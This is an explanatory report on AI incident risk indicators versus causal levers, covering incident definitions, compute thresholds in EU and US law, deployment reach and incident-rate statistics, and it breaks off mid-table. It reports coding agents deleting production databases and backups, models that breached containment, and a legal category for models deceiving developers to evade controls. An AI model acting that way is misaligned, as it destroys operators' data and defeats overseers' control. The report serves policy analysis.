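# Predictive Risk Indicators for AI Incidents and Causal Levers for Intervention

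## What a risk indicator is and what a causal lever is

AI risk indicators are measurable features of an AI system, or of the company behind it, that help predict where the system will cause harm. Candidates include the amount of computation used to train a model, its number of users, and its record of past incidents. A feature can predict harm well even though changing it would prevent none, which is a problem for anyone who acts on these indicators. The same problem arose earlier in medicine and social policy.

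Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 deployments of AI systems and has the staff to examine 20 of them this year. Some are customer-service chatbots, some screen job applicants, and some are coding agents, which write and run code on a company's servers with little supervision. The regulator has to choose which 20 to examine, then decide whether to require anything of their operators, such as a repair, narrower permissions or a suspension.

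Choosing which 20 deployments to examine is largely a prediction problem. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 deployments will cause harm this year if nobody intervenes. A random sample of 20 would include 0.6 of those 30 on average. If a risk score puts six of them in its top 20, the examiners do ten times better than chance. It hardly matters for this purpose why the score works, and it could even be based on the operator's postcode.

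The postcode doesn't help the regulator decide what to require of those six deployments, because moving an operator's office wouldn't make its coding agent safer. For that decision, the regulator needs to know what would happen to each deployment under a given order, compared with what would happen without the order.

Institutions that make decisions about people have often treated predicting an outcome and improving it as the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) reviews automated systems that help decide who gets bail, housing or extra medical care, and observes that their makers mostly test them for predictive accuracy and are not held accountable for improving outcomes. Results in education have been mixed. A data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a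 six-year randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System suggested weak or null effects on student success. The studies differ in design and setting, so the contrast is only suggestive, but nobody could have inferred either result from the accuracy of the predictions.

### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor misread a routine task and deleted the entire production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic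 Co-operation and Development (OECD).

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The nine-second PocketOS incident would have been a near miss if PocketOS had kept one backup out of the agent's reach and restored it before any customer noticed. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which lists new entries in the public AI Incident Database, includes a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane in August 2025 and stopped near oncoming traffic. That event was a near miss if nobody was hurt.

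Definitions of an incident vary, and the definition determines what an indicator is supposed to predict. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and distinguish both from hazards, which are conditions inside a system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in laws and databases and found that they disagree on whether near misses count. The OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's category of "serious incident" require harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's law SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, mostly requires harm too. However, a model deceiving its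 own developer to get around the developer's controls is reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside any test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

A score built to predict European "serious incidents" would therefore predict deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and serious damage to property or the environment. A score built on the wider definition would have many more events to learn from, though it would be less clear how much each one matters. In practice, the extra events are hard to obtain. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also list an unresolved question, which is whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. A regulator with a list of deployments would count it once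 per deployment, while the model's developer might count it as a single fault.

Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents could occur, such as miles for a robotaxi or sessions for a chatbot. A chatbot with ten incidents in a million sessions has had more incidents than one with two in ten thousand, but the second chatbot's rate per session is twenty times as high. Withdrawing the first might prevent more harm in total, even though the second is riskier to use.

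### One factor, four possibilities

A risk indicator is a measurable feature that helps predict incidents, whether or not it causes them. A causal lever is a factor that someone can change to alter the chance or severity of incidents. A factor can be both, but need not be.

Permission to delete a production database is both a risk indicator and a causal lever. An agent with this permission is more likely to cause an accident like the one at PocketOS, so the permission helps predict which deployments will have one. An operator who withdraws it removes the most direct way for the accident to happen. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page lists two other deletions, both reported of OpenAI's coding agent Codex running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent reportedly removed most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory, and another reportedly deleted an engineer's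 production database. Backups stored where the agent cannot write are a slightly different sort of lever, because they reduce the damage from a deletion without making it less likely.

A deployment's count of past incidents may be a risk indicator, but it is not a causal lever. Past incidents can't be undone, and deleting their reports from a database would not make the deployment safer. If the count does predict new incidents, that is probably because a shared cause (a confounder), such as careless testing, led to the past incidents and is still causing new ones. An intervention should then target the testing.

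A lever that is not an indicator is easier to overlook. A lawsuit by Kristie Carrier, also on the AI Incident Database page, alleges that ChatGPT failed to trigger human review of her daughter's conversations about suicide before the daughter died in July 2025. If none of the chatbots on the regulator's list passes such conversations to a person, the missing safeguard cannot help to rank them, yet adding it might save lives. A search of the incident data for the strongest predictors would miss every lever of this kind, because a factor has to vary between systems to predict anything.

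The colour of a chatbot's icon is presumably neither a risk indicator nor a causal lever, but whether it is an indicator depends on the population. If one careless developer made all its icons green, green would become an indicator, though repainting the icons would still not prevent any incidents.

Different organizations also control different levers. PocketOS could have moved its backups. The maker of the code editor could require a person to confirm any irreversible command, and the model's developer could train the model to stop and ask. A regulator can only order or persuade others to do these things, so its effect depends on how well they comply.

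### The notation

Statisticians use a small set of symbols to distinguish prediction from intervention. Liu and colleagues present this notation for decisions about people, and it also applies to decisions about AI systems.

Let X be what the regulator knows about a deployment before acting: the underlying model, its permissions, its number of users, and its record. Let Y be 1 if the deployment has an incident over the following year and 0 if it doesn't. For a given action, such as an order that a person must confirm every deletion, the potential outcomes are Y(1), the outcome the deployment would have with the action in place, and Y(0), the outcome it would have without it. P means probability, E means the expected or average value, and the vertical bar means "among deployments with these features".

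| Quantity | Symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | P(Y \| X), short for P(Y = 1 \| X) | How often deployments with features X have an incident, under whatever mix of actions people took |
| Baseline risk | E[Y(0) \| X] | How often they would have one if nobody took the action |
| Treatment effect | E[Y(1) − Y(0) \| X] | How much the action changes that frequency |

Suppose 10% of coding agents that can write to production databases would have an incident within a year without the confirmation step, and 4% would with it. The baseline risk is 0.10 and the treatment effect is 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, or six fewer incidents per hundred agents. The effect is negative because Y measures harm, and a helpful action reduces it.

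People often mistake predicted risk for baseline risk. Suppose that half of the agents in the historical records already had the confirmation step, that the two halves were otherwise alike, and that X does not include whether an agent had the step. The records will then show incidents in 7% of agents, the average of 10% and 4%. A regulator who took 7% as the risk of leaving an agent without the step would underestimate that risk, which is 10%. The error can also run the other way, because records that predate a reform overstate the risk that remains after it. Liu and colleagues call such forecasts "zombie predictions", a term they take from Koepke and Robinson, two earlier critics of bail algorithms.

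Treatment effects are harder to learn than risks because, for any one deployment, only one of the two potential outcomes ever comes to light. Four imaginary deployments show the gap:

| Deployment | What the regulator did | Y(0), without the order | Y(1), with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Nothing | Incident | Unknown |
| Hiring tool | Nothing | No incident | Unknown |
| Chatbot | Issued the order | Unknown | No incident |
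| Trading agent | Issued the order | Unknown | Incident |

The chatbot had no incident that year, perhaps because the order prevented one, or perhaps because none would have happened anyway. The trading agent did have an incident, which may have happened regardless of the order or may have been caused by it, for instance if the order trained staff to click "confirm" without reading. More data on the same deployment over the same year would not help, because we cannot observe what would have happened that year without the order.

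This applies to software too, because a deployment, with its actual customers and data, goes through the year only once. Engineers can copy a model exactly and run the copies in a test environment with and without the confirmation step, but this shows both outcomes only for the copies in that environment. Estimates of a treatment effect for real deployments therefore compare groups of deployments, and they are only as reliable as the reasons for thinking the groups are alike.

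The notation also depends on two conditions that matter more for AI than for many older uses. First, Y(1) is undefined until someone specifies the action. Liu and colleagues point out that American courts use the same predictions of who will fail to appear for trial to recommend detention for some defendants and supervised release for others. Detention and supervised release are unlikely to have the same effect. The instruction "intervene in the high-risk deployments" also fails to specify an action. Second, acting on one deployment must not affect the outcomes of the others, a condition statisticians call no interference. If 300 of the regulator's 1,000 deployments run on the same model, an order that leads the developer to alter the model changes all 300, so it makes more sense to treat the model as the unit than the deployment.

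### Who uses indicators, and the records they draw on

Developers use indicators while their systems are running. Sidhu and colleagues describe layers of automated monitoring in which fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for failures that both missed. Staff then decide which alerts to investigate and how to respond. The flag does not determine those decisions, even when it concerns a user rather than a system. After the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said that the suspect had earlier described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database, an automated flag reportedly led to a review, and OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police because, in its judgement, the chats showed no credible and imminent threat.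 Automated flags also miss many problems. In one analysis of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents.

A regulator uses indicators to choose whom to audit or ask for information, then decides whether the findings warrant an order. Wei and Heim list audits and regulatory action as separate options for an agency that receives an incident report, alongside sharing or publishing the information. Insurers, which the same paper includes among the users of incident data, have an easier task when setting premiums because they need little more than a good estimate of risk. They can use a postcode if it predicts claims well. Levers start to matter when an insurer offers a discount for a safeguard or refuses cover without one, because it is then relying on the safeguard to reduce claims.

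Incident researchers mostly decide what to study next. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, for example, sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing coverage.

Much of this work draws on three public collections. The AI Incident Database, open since November 2020, takes submissions from the public, which editors then review. Its incident numbers have reached at least 1836, though these are identifiers and the exact count may differ. Atherton, its lead editor, reports 148 additions between May and July 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times larger, at about 19,533 entries, partly because software compiles it from news reports and partly because it includes hazards. One entry, for example, covers a warning from Denmark's central bank about AI and cyber risk. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a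 language model to sort incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity of harm, and adds no new events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of incidents sorted at 1,600. None of the three totals measures how often AI causes harm, since each depends on what people notice and report. Experts can also disagree about how severe a known incident is. When two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

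## Compute as an indicator of AI risk

A newly trained AI model has no incident record, so a regulator who wants to examine it before release needs another indicator of risk. The European Union and some American states have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold in EU law is 10^25 FLOP.

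### From compute to capability to harm

Training compute is an indirect indicator of risk. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more damage, whether a criminal misuses it or it goes wrong in ordinary use. A regulator who infers risk from compute relies on both of these links.

Good evidence supports the first step, at least for models built in the same way. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that this step rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its developer adds compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Comparisons between models built by different methods are less reliable because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. A model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 is therefore probably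 weaker than one that took 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold from distillation.

Developers can also use more compute at inference, meaning each time the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or try several solutions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount at inference can make up for a roughly hundredfold difference in training compute. They warn that such figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure how much training compute can be saved this way.

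A developer could exploit any of these gaps to keep a model under a legal threshold. The developer would then avoid the extra duties, even though the model would be about as capable as one above the threshold.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that models for different modalities, such as text, images and video, use vastly different amounts of compute. Training an image generator that can produce sexual abuse material takes far less compute than training a leading language model, so a single compute threshold can't indicate the same level of risk for both.

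The second step, from capability to harm, depends on what happens after training. A developer can keep a model behind filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack, and withdraw it at any time. If the developer instead posts the same model on a public website, anyone can download it, remove the safeguards and keep a copy permanently. The training compute is the same in both cases. Bommasani and colleagues argue that compute predicts risk poorly partly because it does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how people adopt it.

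Training compute is the same for every deployment of a model, so it can't rank those deployments by risk. If 300 of the regulator's 1,000 deployments run on one model, a coding agent among them that can delete a production database has the same training compute as a chatbot that recommends recipes.

### One model's compute and an actor's access to compute

Regulators measure the compute used to train a model differently from the compute a company or government has access to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, from FLOP per second, the speed of the hardware. Proposals for regulating hardware often mention clusters of 10^20 FLOP per second. At full speed, such a cluster would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and a run of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. Real runs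 take longer because chips spend time waiting for data.

Access to compute indicates what an actor could do next, but that may not be training a large model. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that about 60% of AI compute goes to uses other than training publicly released models, mainly research experiments and running models for customers, and they expect this share to reach 70% in 2027. An actor with a huge cluster and no large model of its own could run many copies of someone else's published model. Conversely, a small firm with hardly any hardware can deploy a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by paying its developer for access.

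### Thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category a model can enter in two ways.

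A model can be classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text of 27 July 2026). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if the Commission is not convinced.

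The provider then has to evaluate the model, test it with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring but did not change these duties (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

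The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These criteria include training compute, the number of parameters, the size of the data set, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a modest model that operates other software unsupervised could qualify. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

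The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it is unclear whether it has designated any on criteria other than compute. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission's account of the panel's November 2026 meeting, mentions first enforcement actions and requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, but no designations.

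California and New York set the compute threshold ten times higher and also consider the developer's revenue. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
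|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption the provider can contest | Notice to the Commission, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; above the revenue line, a published plan for managing catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
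| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government, including safety test results | Rescinded in January 2025 |

The revenue test is a reasonable measure of which developers can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of which ones are dangerous. Before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues advised against thresholds based on general features of the developer because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. Under a rule like California's, a start-up with little revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has to report incidents but doesn't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

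### The argument over compute as a filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve evaluation, but not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs.

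The main advantage of compute as an indicator is that it is available early. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas dangerous capabilities only show up in tests afterwards, and effects on society only after release. A regulator who wants a developer to handle its training data carefully can't wait for usage figures. Outside verification matters too. When a New York law on automated hiring tools left employers to decide whether it applied to them, many treated themselves as exempt. With compute, companies that run data centres can at least check a developer's claim about how much it used.

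In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that the compute thresholds governments have set are likely to fail. Many of the techniques that have improved models most add little or nothing to training compute. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, as legislators must do to set a threshold.

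Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they disagree about how much that matters. The answer depends on how the regulator treats models above and below the threshold. If crossing it only triggers a notice and some tests, flagging a harmless model wastes some time and money. Missing a dangerous model could be much worse, especially if officials assume that every model below the threshold is safe. Compute is therefore easier to defend as a filter when regulators have another way to catch the dangerous models it misses, as they do under Annex XIII.

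Bommasani and colleagues similarly conclude that compute thresholds should not be used alone and, if governments use them at all, may work best as an inexpensive first screen. They see promise in thresholds based on risk evaluations or actual impact. However, experts haven't agreed on which evaluations to trust, and developers who publish their models often don't know who uses them.

### How many models cross the line

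A compute threshold is a useful filter only while it narrows the set of models to examine. Pistillo and Villalobos's reading of data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, put about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. By April 2025 there were about 30, including two above 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning. A year later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more would probably cross the EU threshold within months.

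Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and estimated how much of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that amount among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

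The forecast relies on Epoch's database, which only includes notable models and so probably misses some, especially smaller ones. The forecast total also includes models that EU law won't cover because their developers release them only outside Europe. But even the low end of the interval is more than three times the April 2025 count.

Suppose that five of the 30 models flagged in April 2025, or one in six, were dangerous enough to need urgent attention. If five of 165 flagged models are that dangerous in 2028, the share will be one in 33, and the regulator will need either many more evaluators or a second filter. The number of dangerous models may also grow, however.

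Governments and experts have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi reported. Article 51 requires the Commission to act when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. It can draw on six studies on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds, that its Joint Research Centre released in October 2025 (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

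The 10^25 FLOP threshold is hard to update, partly because there are good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. The largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold no longer singles out the leading models and could be raised. But algorithms also keep improving, so developers can now use less than 10^25 FLOP to train a model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023, which is a reason to lower it.

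Which way the threshold should move depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the condition as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which favours a threshold that rises with the frontier. Kumar and Manning tested one such rule, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models every year. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. A moving threshold would also make it harder for companies to plan, since a rival's training run could change their obligations.

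### Capability and the harm recorded so far

Another objection to using compute as a risk indicator comes from past incidents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which AI deployments lead to harm. It found that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with capability. Many incidents involved single-purpose systems far less powerful than the models that compute thresholds cover. CSET concluded that policies based on capability, using compute as a proxy, miss significant risks from the careless design and use of weaker systems.

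This is a serious problem for a regulator concerned with everyday harm, because a compute threshold would exempt most of the hiring tools on the regulator's list, however much they harmed applicants.

The finding is weaker evidence about the risk of individual systems, because a database of incidents leaves out the systems that caused none. Suppose 8,000 deployments of simple tools caused 80 incidents and 500 deployments of frontier models caused 20. Simple tools would account for 80% of the incidents, but a frontier deployment would be four times as likely to cause one (4% against 1%). Safeguards could also hide a relationship between compute and risk if developers protect their most capable models best.

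The finding has almost no bearing on rare catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands. Suppose 30 models above the threshold had each been in use for two years without a catastrophe, or 60 model-years in total. If the true risk were 5% per model per year and the models were independent, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the record would be reasonable evidence against a risk that high. At 1%, though, the chance would be 55%. A risk of 1% per model per year would be alarming, but the incident data couldn't distinguish it from a risk of nearly zero.

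Evidence about catastrophic risk has to come from elsewhere, mainly from tests of dangerous capabilities and from near misses. The containment breaches that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about are some evidence that capability contributes to risk, because a model needs considerable skill to get out of a restricted environment. But they don't show that 10^25 FLOP or any other figure is the right threshold.

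### When compute is a lever

An existing model's training compute and its count of past incidents can't be changed, so neither is a causal lever. Compute can be a lever for future models, to the extent that developers can't replace it with something else. Cutting a planned training run from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would probably produce a less capable model with less potential for harm. But if the developer made up the difference by distilling a larger model, the new model might be just as dangerous despite its lower recorded compute.

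Access to compute can be a lever even after training, because running a model takes hardware. A government that shut down a data centre would stop the copies of the model running there, but not copies elsewhere.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine hardware controls with government regulation to prevent dangerous training runs. Chips would enforce a limit on the size of training runs or stop working without a valid licence. Governments would keep a registry of chips, require sellers to check their customers' identities, and restrict production and exports. They acknowledge that some of the hardware controls aren't ready to deploy, and they don't assume that governments already have the political will to adopt the plan.

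A cap on training compute would slow AI progress without stopping it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) predicts that models would keep improving under a treaty with such a cap, through better data and algorithms. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/g^t after t years. With a threefold improvement each year, what takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years, which is well below the EU threshold.

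The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The 95% interval for the halving time was five to 14 months. These figures predate much of the recent growth in inference compute, so the current rate could lie outside that range.

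| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Compute needed in three years for what takes 10^26 FLOP now | Time until it takes only 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

Even so, a cap could make a large difference. Kumar and Manning estimate that compute for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows at least 12-fold a year, or more than 1,700-fold over three years. If compute were frozen and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 27-fold over three years.

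To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the cap by a factor of three every year, and each reduction would make it harder to enforce. After three years, a cap that began at 10^26 FLOP would be down to 3.7 × 10^24, and the cluster described earlier could finish a run of that size in about ten hours. Many more companies could afford such a run, and inspectors would have less time to notice it. Countries outside the agreement could also catch up quickly. Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

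Someone would also have to decide how far to lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than before. They chose compute over such tests as the main trigger because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Using the tests to set the cap partly reintroduces this weakness, and they recommend a large safety margin until evaluation improves.

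## Deployment breadth and past incidents as indicators

After a model's release, a regulator can look at how widely people use it and what has already gone wrong, neither of which can be inferred from training compute. Both seem relevant to risk, since more users give a system more chances to harm someone, and a developer with ten past incidents seems more worrying than one with none. However, ranking systems by incident count can easily put them in the wrong order, because the count depends on more than how dangerous each system is.

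### The three parts of an incident count

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, split an incident count into three parts: how often a system causes harm per unit of use (its hazard, h), how much people use it (its exposure, E), and the chance that someone notices a harmful event and reports it (p). Multiplying the three gives the number of reports to expect:

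reported incidents = h × E × p

If reports double, it could mean that the system has become twice as dangerous, that twice as many people use it, or that journalists are paying it twice as much attention, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Take two systems over the same year:

| System | Reported incidents | Sessions | Reported incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 million | 0.4 |
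| B | 6 | 2 million | 3 |

System A causes the most total harm, assuming that the incidents are about equally severe, so a regulator who wants to know where most of the harm is happening now should look at A. System B has the highest hazard per use, at 7.5 times A's rate. If B grew to A's size and stayed as hazardous, it would cause 300 incidents a year, so a regulator concerned about which system could do the most harm as it spreads should look at B.

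Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between A's and B's incident rates, even though B had only six incidents. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval is 1.1 to 6.5 per million sessions for B and 0.29 to 0.54 for A, so the two don't overlap.

Differences in reporting are harder to rule out. Suppose A is a consumer chatbot that journalists follow closely, and half of its incidents reach a database. B's customers are companies that prefer to keep failures quiet, and only one in ten of its incidents reaches the database. Then A actually had 80 incidents and B had 60. The two systems do similar total harm, but B is nearly 40 times as hazardous per session as A.

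The opposite error is also possible. A would be the more hazardous system if B's incidents were more than 7.5 times as likely to become known. A difference that large is quite possible between different kinds of system. People notice when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, but an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never learn why.

### What breadth captures and what it misses

Deployment breadth is the number of people, organisations or products that rely on a system. It is a rough proxy for exposure and indicates how far a single fault could spread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. A defect in one provider's model could therefore cause losses for thousands of companies at once.

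Shared models can make the worst case much worse without changing the expected number of incidents. Suppose 300 deployments run on one model, and each has a 1% chance of an incident this year. If the incidents are independent, the expected number is three, and the chance of ten or more is about one in a thousand. Now suppose the 1% comes entirely from a flaw in the model that would cause an incident in every deployment at once. The expected number is still three, but there is a 99% chance of no incidents and a 1% chance of 300.

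Like training compute, deployment breadth doesn't reflect what a system has permission to do. It also doesn't reflect where the system is used or how much harm a mistake there could cause. A mistake in a summary of a patient's allergies could kill someone, while a similar mistake in a summary of a football match is a nuisance.

The number of users can also be a poor measure of how much AI is used. One person may ask a chatbot three questions a month while another runs a coding agent every night. Trout and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that a company's AI usage tends to jump when it moves from a pilot to production. A regulator who tracked only registered accounts could miss such a jump.

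### Reach in EU law

The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act to decide whether to designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Two of these criteria concern the number of users. One is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Commission must presume once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption covers only market impact, so a model with 10,000 business users doesn't automatically count as posing systemic risk. The other criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no figure.

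*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, for example by typing a prompt. The definition excludes people who only read AI-generated text or receive an automated decision, because counting them would put almost every internet user within the reach of the major models. The paper is one of the six studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, but the proposal is the researchers' own and doesn't commit the Commission.

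Under their proposal, companies that offer access to a model would report its number of users each month. For a website or app with accounts, companies would count the registered users who sent more than a minimum number of requests. For one that doesn't require an account, they would count IP addresses instead.

Counting users is harder when customers access the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call it. One API customer could be a single researcher or an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the app's operator report as well, and they accept that this would cause a little double counting. The authority would add up the reports for each model.

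They expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report. The number of users would start to count towards systemic risk only at a much higher level, perhaps millions. They don't give exact figures because very little public information exists on how many people in the EU use each model. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

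They think public data can't fill the gap. Downloads, search volume, news coverage and stars on GitHub (a website where programmers share code) measure a model's popularity in some sense but can't show how many people used it last month. Surveys fail because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

They argue for counting users because a slight political or cultural bias in a chatbot's answers, which hardly matters in one conversation, could shift public opinion if millions of people heard it every day. This could happen even if the model isn't especially capable. They consider such harm less severe than the harm advanced capabilities might cause, and they don't think a model's reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they believe harm from reach is almost certainly occurring already.

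This is a plausible argument about how harm could arise, but Röttger and colleagues didn't test whether widely used models have more incidents, in total or per use. They also set aside models in critical settings such as hospitals and power grids, where a small number of users may matter most.

Their definition suits chatbots better than tools that make decisions about other people. If 50 recruiters use a hiring tool to screen 200,000 applicants, the definition counts the recruiters toward the reach of the underlying model but not the applicants, who bear most of the risk.

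Classifying models by reach might also trigger the wrong duties. In the draft code of practice that Röttger and colleagues examined, the main risks and several of the duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, concerned dangerous capabilities. They thought most of the other duties were general enough to cover bias too, but a regulator would need staff who understand both bias and dangerous capabilities.

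### News reports compared with mandatory reports

Regulators rarely have a full record of incidents to compare with news coverage, but self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to test how much a regulator could learn from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the media.

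Their method comes from public health, where officials have long had to act on late and incomplete case counts. They correct an incident series for reporting delay, divide it by a measure of exposure where one exists, and adjust for media attention. Statistical tools then look for changes in the series, and a set of rules assigns each month to one of six phases according to the level of risk and its recent trend:

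| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident yet |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
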